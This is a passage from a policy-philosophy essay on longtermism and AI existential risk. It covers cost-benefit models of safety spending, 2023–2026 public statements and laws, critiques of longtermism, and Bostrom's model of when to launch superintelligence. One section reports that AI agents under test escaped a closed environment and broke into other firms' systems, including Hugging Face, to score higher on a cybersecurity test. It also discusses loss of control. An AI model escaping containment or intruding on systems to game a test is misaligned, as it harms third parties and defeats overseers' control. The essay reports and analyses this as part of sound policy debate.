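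The remaining difference is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges that would let a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Cost-benefit analysis can include some of these goods if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. In one precedent, the US Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If each American would give $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists would be free to persuade the public to give more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not pushing for policies beyond what the public will pay for. They argue that without this commitment, people alive today might fear that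 longtermists would use political power to impose burdens on them, and refuse to cooperate at all.

In the EA Forum discussion of Shulman and Thornley's article, a commenter who calls *The Precipice* his own book, and so is apparently Ord, denies that longtermism has to demand too much of present people. He writes that many moral views make it especially bad for one generation to end humanity, for reasons that can concern the past as well as the future. People who believe that everyone matters equally, wherever they live, don't usually conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. Longtermists can accept similar limits on what present people owe to future ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord made the modest suggestion that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protecting humanity's future.

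Thornley replied that the overshoot argument applies only to the case based on the vast number of possible future lives. He accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem, but objected that a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs. This makes those arguments less useful to an agency choosing between programmes, but it doesn't make them wrong. Ord also concedes, through his examples of moral limits, that policy cannot be based only on adding up future lives.

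### How much of national income?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what share of GDP the United States should spend on making it less dangerous. He first compares AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He doesn't rely on this comparison, because Americans may have given up too much or too little. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. The amount worth spending also depends on how much of the risk the spending can remove.

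In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole population. This person divides their income between consumption, c, and safety, x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no disaster, and β reduces that value because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. The right side is the benefit of spending it on safety, which is the resulting fall in the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of surviving. The person should keep spending on safety until the two are equal. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

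s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on safety rises by 1%. Jones starts with a low figure of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times average annual consumption. Multiplying these gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so spending should be a little under 1.8% of GDP.

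His full model has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to only 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This share of GDP is far higher than the rough estimate of 1.8% because, at the best level of spending in the full model, a 1% increase lowers the risk by 0.275%, not 0.01%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

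| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
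| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove four fifths of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk.

For the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This more than triples the value that extinction would destroy, but optimal spending less than doubles, because each further dollar removes less risk and cuts in consumption become more painful. Adding all 10¹⁴ lives from Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate would raise optimal spending to about 93% of GDP, which illustrates how excessive the spending implied by the longtermist argument can be.

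Counting future generations can also change whether any spending is justified. Jones finds that if the risk is 0.1% and his other baseline assumptions are unchanged, people who count only themselves should spend nothing, because they would gain more from consuming even the first dollar than from using it to reduce the risk. Counting one future generation as well would justify spending about 5% of GDP. In his model, the decision whether to spend anything therefore depends most on population ethics when the risk is low or hard to reduce.

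Because the true values are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, such as a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. If future generations don't count, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1% across the runs. The best share is at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. If one future generation counts, the average rises to 18.4% and the proportion of runs with no spending falls to 15%. Raising the maximum risk to 10% instead of counting that generation increases the average slightly more, to 20.7%. These averages are not themselves the best policy, because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which assumptions are true.

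Later versions kept the main results, with slightly more cautious wording. In January 2025, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", then changed this to "could be optimal" in March. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. The book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports the same 1%, now more than $310 billion a year, and an average of slightly over 8%.

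### Guesses about what money can do

Jones and the team of Shulman and Thornley agree that the United States spends too little, but they make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is that $400 billion lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by half a point. The cost of reducing risk by one percentage point is therefore about 150 times higher in Jones's model. The two estimates cover somewhat different dangers and use somewhat different measures, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Neither estimate is based on observations of how spending changes the risk of catastrophe.

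Jones's figure is high despite such ineffective spending because he values the lives at stake so highly. But if spending were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the optimal amount in his model would be zero. Shulman and Thornley's package fails the cost-benefit test on their most cautious valuation, which counts only Americans alive in 2025, if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

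The EA Forum commenter objected that government analysts distrust speculative estimates that lead to large budgets. He also pointed out that a package can pass a cost-benefit test on average while some of its parts fail, and that governments can choose to fund only the best parts. Thornley replied that more realistic assumptions would probably make each part worthwhile, and added a paragraph with higher benefit-cost ratios. He also argued that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. But readers can't assume the estimates are unbiased, because people who study catastrophes for a living may overestimate both the danger and their ability to reduce it.

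### Who would pay

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calls Jones's main conclusion apparently incontrovertible but notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay. A government can give the vaccines it buys to its own citizens first, but a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else as well. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, for example, the package saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. Other countries therefore have a reason to wait for the United States to pay.

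Chevalier examined US spending on defence against asteroids to see what governments do in a similar case. She estimated the annual chance of a collision that would devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guessed that American efforts had halved it. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost she generously put at $3 billion. The government was therefore acting as if a life were worth about $750,000, a tenth of the value Jones would use. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend very little.

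This does not show that $750,000 is the right value, and Chevalier does not claim it does. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so a lack of public support is unlikely to explain the low spending. People may find small probabilities hard to judge, or they may disagree with how Jones assesses extinction, since Jones assumes it is just the sum of everyone's deaths. Someone who agrees with Parfit would also count the loss of humanity itself, which makes the low spending even harder to justify.

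Chevalier expects AI to be a harder case than asteroids because countries can profit from developing AI quickly, while nobody profits from leaving an asteroid on course for the Earth. If the United States restricts development, other countries may take more risks. Companies face a similar problem, which Jones, quoted by Gilson, compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may think it safer to stay in the race than to leave it to the others, even if all would be better off slowing down. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, could fund safety research.

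Smaller countries have even less reason to act alone. The EA Forum commenter estimated that Shulman and Thornley's package would do about 25 times worse on a cost-benefit test in Britain, which has a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at about a fifth as much. Even their most favourable benefit-cost ratio, 20, would then fall below one. Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. The commenter replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every side would gain. Thornley agreed, but was somewhat optimistic because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the treaty was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined, and more so if others did.

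The commenter also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade many people. Civil servants may have to use it, the commenter argued, but it bores or repels many of the voters and politicians who decide on large new programmes, while concern for future generations can move them. Thornley agreed that longtermists could appeal to future generations to win support for policies that pass a cost-benefit test, since his proposal limits which policies they should ask for, not the reasons they may give.

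## Public statements and laws, 2023 to 2026: extinction and present harm as the stated reasons

Thornley's proposal leaves longtermists free to appeal to future generations when campaigning for a policy. Yet the best-known public statements about AI since 2023 have mostly warned instead of extinction, mass casualties, economic damage or a loss of human control. Someone who counts only people alive today can object to all of these. During the same period, critics argued that longtermism still shapes the debate and draws attention away from people AI already harms.

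### The reasons on paper

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

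The sentence gives no reason why extinction would be bad, but its comparison with nuclear war fits some views better than others. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people and the survivors recovered, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad for someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today. On the total view, with Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, it would be about 20,000 times as bad, so listing the two dangers side by side greatly understates the difference. Total utilitarians could still sign the statement without accepting that the dangers are equal.

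Company rules and laws need a more exact definition of harm so that people can tell when they apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, set a much lower threshold for "critical harm," at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. California's SB 53, enacted the same year, uses a similar definition with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

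Dividing New York's $1 billion by its 100 victims gives $10 million, roughly the value of a statistical life. That may be a coincidence, but it shows how close these definitions are to ordinary safety regulation. Such a threshold determines when a duty applies but doesn't rank the disasters above it, so an event that kills 100 people and one that kills everyone both qualify. Legislators could vote for the same text whether they give future generations enormous weight or none.

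The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, covers a wider range of harms. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control over AI systems and ordinary unreliability, and systemic risks include effects on jobs.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July 2026 with 1,224 signatures from people at leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow such progress in case the world needs them, but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

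In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, names the loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as the main risks. He also describes what people would lose if nobody built the technology. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

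| Document | Harm named | Whose interests it cites | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | Nobody in particular | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Victims and those who bear the economic loss | Not in the definition |
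| RAISE Act, text of June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Victims and those who bear the economic loss | Not in the definition |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects | Users, workers and the wider public | Not in its categories of risk |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI progress beyond human understanding or control | Industry, government and society at large | Not mentioned, though it hopes for a "dramatically better future" |
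| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Patients, the public and democratic countries | Not in his two main reasons for slowing down |

The table supports a limited version of the claim that population ethics has receded. Bostrom's 2003 argument relied on the number of people who could live later, and none of these documents does. But the earliest already leaves those people out, so the table can't show a decline after 2023. It also compares different kinds of writing. Bostrom wrote for philosophers, who expect an author to defend every premise, whereas legislators and petition organisers need support from people who disagree about premises. Open Philanthropy is a better test because the same organisation went from judging grants by the long-term future to judging them by the danger to billions of people.

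We also can't be certain of people's motives from the table. Mowshowitz thinks the employees' letter attracted so many signatures partly because it did not spell out the existential threats, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of them. The comments that individual signatories published support this. Neel Nanda, who advised effective altruists in 2022 to leave longtermism out of their introductions and now works at Google DeepMind, wrote about the speed of progress and the incentives to ignore risks. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, hoped for a "Multipolar galaxy" that artificial superintelligences would make possible. That hope is closer to Bostrom's settled galaxies than to the RAISE Act, but readers could not have inferred it from the letter.

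Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter understated the danger. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He suspected that most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security failures, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He objected that the letter didn't mention extinction, not that it didn't mention future generations. By 2026, some public appeals had become milder than the 2023 statement about extinction, which matters even to people who give moral weight only to those alive now.

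The signatories were also a minority of their companies' employees. By one count on the day of publication, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's, although Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

### The charge of neglecting people harmed now

Some critics argue that longtermism does damage whether or not its supporters mention it in public. Émile P. Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, made this objection in *Against longtermism*, a 2021 Aeon essay. The philosopher Alice Crary draws on Torres in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. As she describes it, longtermists claim that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous and promising period. They also accept the total view's claim that extra happy people make the world better. If both claims are true, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction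 is a huge achievement. Crary concludes that this would seem to justify almost any means, even steps that led to the deaths of millions of people in the near future.

Torres similarly writes in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* that longtermists trivialise the Second World War and the Holocaust by reducing morality to numbers, and so give themselves a "moral excuse" to play down comparable atrocities in future. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with Torres, presents the promise of "astronomical future value" as a way to rationalise conduct that would otherwise look wrong.

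Crary's main example is climate change. In their books, Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could cause human extinction or would leave survivors who recover. She objects that this question makes the deaths and displacement that warming already causes, mainly among racialised and Indigenous groups, seem less urgent. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, by making the world politically unstable, than to cause it directly. Crary sees no reason why an indirect cause should matter less. In principle it shouldn't, since a longtermist can multiply the chance that warming leads to instability by the chance that instability leads to extinction. Whether the product exceeds the risk from AI is a factual question, and both numbers are very hard to estimate.

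Crary also cites Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, in which he argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary replies that he has not given up the reasoning behind the original claim. That claim follows from judging present lives by their effects on a very large future, and it doesn't require anyone to think a poor person's happiness counts for less.

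The critics are right that the total view, if nothing limits it, ranks lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million above preventing a disaster that is certain to kill 50 million people now. This holds even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future people. Shulman and Thornley made a similar objection to longtermist policy.

The usual reply, which Thornley also encountered, is that longtermists can accept moral limits, such as a rule against harming some people for the sake of others. Crary grants that many longtermists oppose extreme measures, but finds few safeguards in their reasoning. Such a rule would also answer only part of her objection, because a donor who spends everything on AI safety and nothing on flood relief harms nobody. To answer the charge of neglect, a longtermist needs a further reason to help people now, such as a special duty to them or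 an agreement to divide the budget like the one Karnofsky imagined.

Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, offers a way to avoid the choice. He argues, in an essay Crary quotes, that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future, and will have been worth doing even if this is not a decisive moment in history. Crary rejects this too. She thinks effective altruists measure wellbeing too abstractly to see injustices that have a particular history, and that the question of whether more happy people would be a moral gain is empty. She thinks philosophers should dissolve the puzzles of population ethics instead of solving them, because whether an action is right or wrong depends partly on just and unjust relationships between people.

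Crary's approach would dispose of Arrhenius's impossibility theorem along with the total view. But a government choosing between a flood barrier and a programme against engineered pandemics would still have to decide how much the survival of humanity matters, even if it never wrote down a formula. Crary's approach would change who makes that decision and what they discuss.

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute, direct a related criticism at the companies that build AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that this effort produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its leaders use the language of "safety" to escape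 accountability. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that these beliefs are only loosely connected and questions whether the label explains anything.

Even if the history is correct, it doesn't establish whether advanced AI might kill everyone. The complaint about accountability doesn't depend on the history, and anyone can check it against what companies do. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers stop trying to build a system that can do everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. Soares would probably welcome that advice, though his reason is fear of extinction.

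The public documents don't rely on the total view, so none of these objections to it refutes them. To answer the documents, critics have to show that the danger is exaggerated or that talking about it has bad effects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects the first point to the wider debate. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change look better by comparison. People who fund AI safety for the sake of the living have the same reason to reconsider if the risk turns out to be small.

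### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports the committee's view and adds an objection on behalf of poorer countries, quoting an earlier criticism that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

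*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into separate claims and finds most of them poorly supported. One claim is that the warnings increased excitement about AI and investment in it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Another claim is that the warnings give technology executives too much influence. The paper acknowledges that executives who promote self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms, but raises doubt about whether talk of extinction contributed to their prominence. It also acknowledges that a warning can distract if it concerns only abstract future systems and explicitly dismisses present problems.

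It is easier to test whether warnings change what ordinary readers care about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

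In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. Only the June study included all three kinds of rating.

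If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of immediate harms changed. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a result is significant if this value is below 0.05.

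| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
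| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the impact rating in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The effect did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every kind of outcome. The headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale, so participants had taken them in. A blog post about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms. After the adjustment, only the February result supports that stronger claim.

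In the June study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones but rated their impact about the same. Someone who agreed with Parfit would rate the end of humanity as far worse than biased decisions or misinformation. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to express such a difference, but the result fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't judge extinction uniquely bad unless they are prompted to think about the long-term future.

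Reading five headlines is a weak test of the possible effects of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result also does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Hoes herself, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce alertness to present ones.

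The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once argued that concern about extinction distracts from immediate harms, but has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes a version of the argument about individual opinions from one about the groups that campaign for policy, and thinks experience has supported neither. In his view, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate. A commenter on the blog post noted that concern about immediate harms could still reduce concern about extinction.

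The charge is hardest to dismiss when it is about budgets, because a donor can't spend the same dollar on both bias and extinction, even though a reader can worry about both at once. The large share of Open Philanthropy's funding that went to longtermist causes left less for everything else. Critics who think that was a mistake have to argue about the value of the grants, as Thorstad and Lifland did, because an experiment on public opinion can't settle the question.

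Campaigners may have a practical reason to emphasise nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, including the Centre for Future Generations, so they have an interest in the answer.

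### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Altman supported him, but President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

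The breach gave people who feared a loss of control a real case to cite, where before they had relied mostly on forecasts and general arguments about how an intelligent system might behave. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He argues that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and fears that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. His other main reason for slowing down is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors.

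He also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people effectively or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Now researchers can study the faults directly, and he believes a year or two of more work could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz changed his mind for a similar reason. Before the breach he opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and correct severe problems.

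These are changes in beliefs about how likely a disaster is and how much people can do to prevent it. Every calculation from Lewis to Jones uses both, and neither concerns the value of people who might never exist. In Jones's model, a higher risk justifies more safety spending even if future generations are given no weight. Still, one break-in is weak evidence about the chance of extinction. The internet attack that Amodei fears would meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, but it would leave humanity's long-term future largely intact.

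Public appeals began leaving out future generations before the breach, so the breach can't be the main reason for the omission. On 13 July 2026, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates issued "We Must Act Now". CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) reports that they urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They were concerned for the people who will live through the transformation.

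In the autumn, public debate turned to who should control the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The legislation would also limit how far AI systems could improve themselves without human involvement and give governments a way to pace progress at the frontier. By then, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged companies to accept similar outside checks, and the United States had set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei again cites medicine, poverty reduction and the quality of human life as reasons to build AI, and cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as reasons for caution.

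Amodei still rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That would remove the worry about authoritarian states. If some danger remained, the choice would depend on whether the benefits of earlier AI outweigh the risk of disaster. Bostrom's 2003 advice on that question differed between the two views.

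## When to build superintelligence: a choice on which the two views still disagree

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again gave separate advice on speed for each view. He defines the person-affecting standpoint as judging a policy by whether it serves people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The impersonal standpoint counts everyone equally, whenever they live, and, like the total view, treats extra happy lives as a gain.

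People who take the person-affecting standpoint have more reason to hurry with risky technology. Almost everyone alive today will otherwise die within a century, and a superintelligence that served human interests could probably keep those still living healthy indefinitely. From the impersonal standpoint, speed matters mainly because it can raise or lower existential risk. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, so it helps to shorten that period. Others come from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Bostrom compares hurrying through such a step to running across a minefield, which does not make the mines less dangerous. More preparation makes the step safer but leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer.

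The book's last sentence says that, at least "from an impersonal and secular perspective", our principal moral priority is to reduce existential risk and make good use of humanity's cosmic resources. A reader who rejects the impersonal perspective need not accept that priority. Bostrom did not work out in detail what such a reader should want until 2026.

### Forty years of life against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds with moral status. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

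His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If new medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

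(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. In the main example, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, the fraction is 40/1,400, or just under 3%, which gives the limit of 97%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. In the 20-year case, doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

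The 97% figure depends on giving full weight to years of life many centuries away. Suppose people care 3% less about each successive year, the paper's medium discount rate. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. A person can therefore count only people alive today, expect superintelligence to extend life by more than a thousand years, and still refuse a 50% risk.

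### How long to wait

Few people think the only options are now and never. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research lowers the risk by the same fraction each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best delay in years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is negative, it is best to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

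(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

and then launch, however high the risk was at the start. Above that level, another year of research does more for the life expectancy of people alive today than a year of ordinary deaths takes away. Below it, the deaths matter more.

The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
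|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader pointed out the error in a comment on the online discussion of the paper, and the formula gives 31.4.

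Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, and very slow research removes too little to justify a long wait. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best policy for people alive today is to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five.

The best time to launch in this model depends on how far the risk has fallen, so each year of progress brings the launch a year closer. This answers another worry from the reader who noticed the misprint, that a society using the model would postpone the launch forever because it would repeat the calculation each year and find that the average person still had 40 years left.

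Further assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the basic model recommends waiting eight months. Adding a discount rate of 3% lengthens the delay to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, since someone who discounts the future wants the better life sooner.

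Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He models this by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, with a medium setting taken from health economics. In the same example, with discounting and the better quality of life, the best delay becomes 1.1 years. But this setting describes someone fairly bold, who would refuse the coin toss but accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of the rest of their life.

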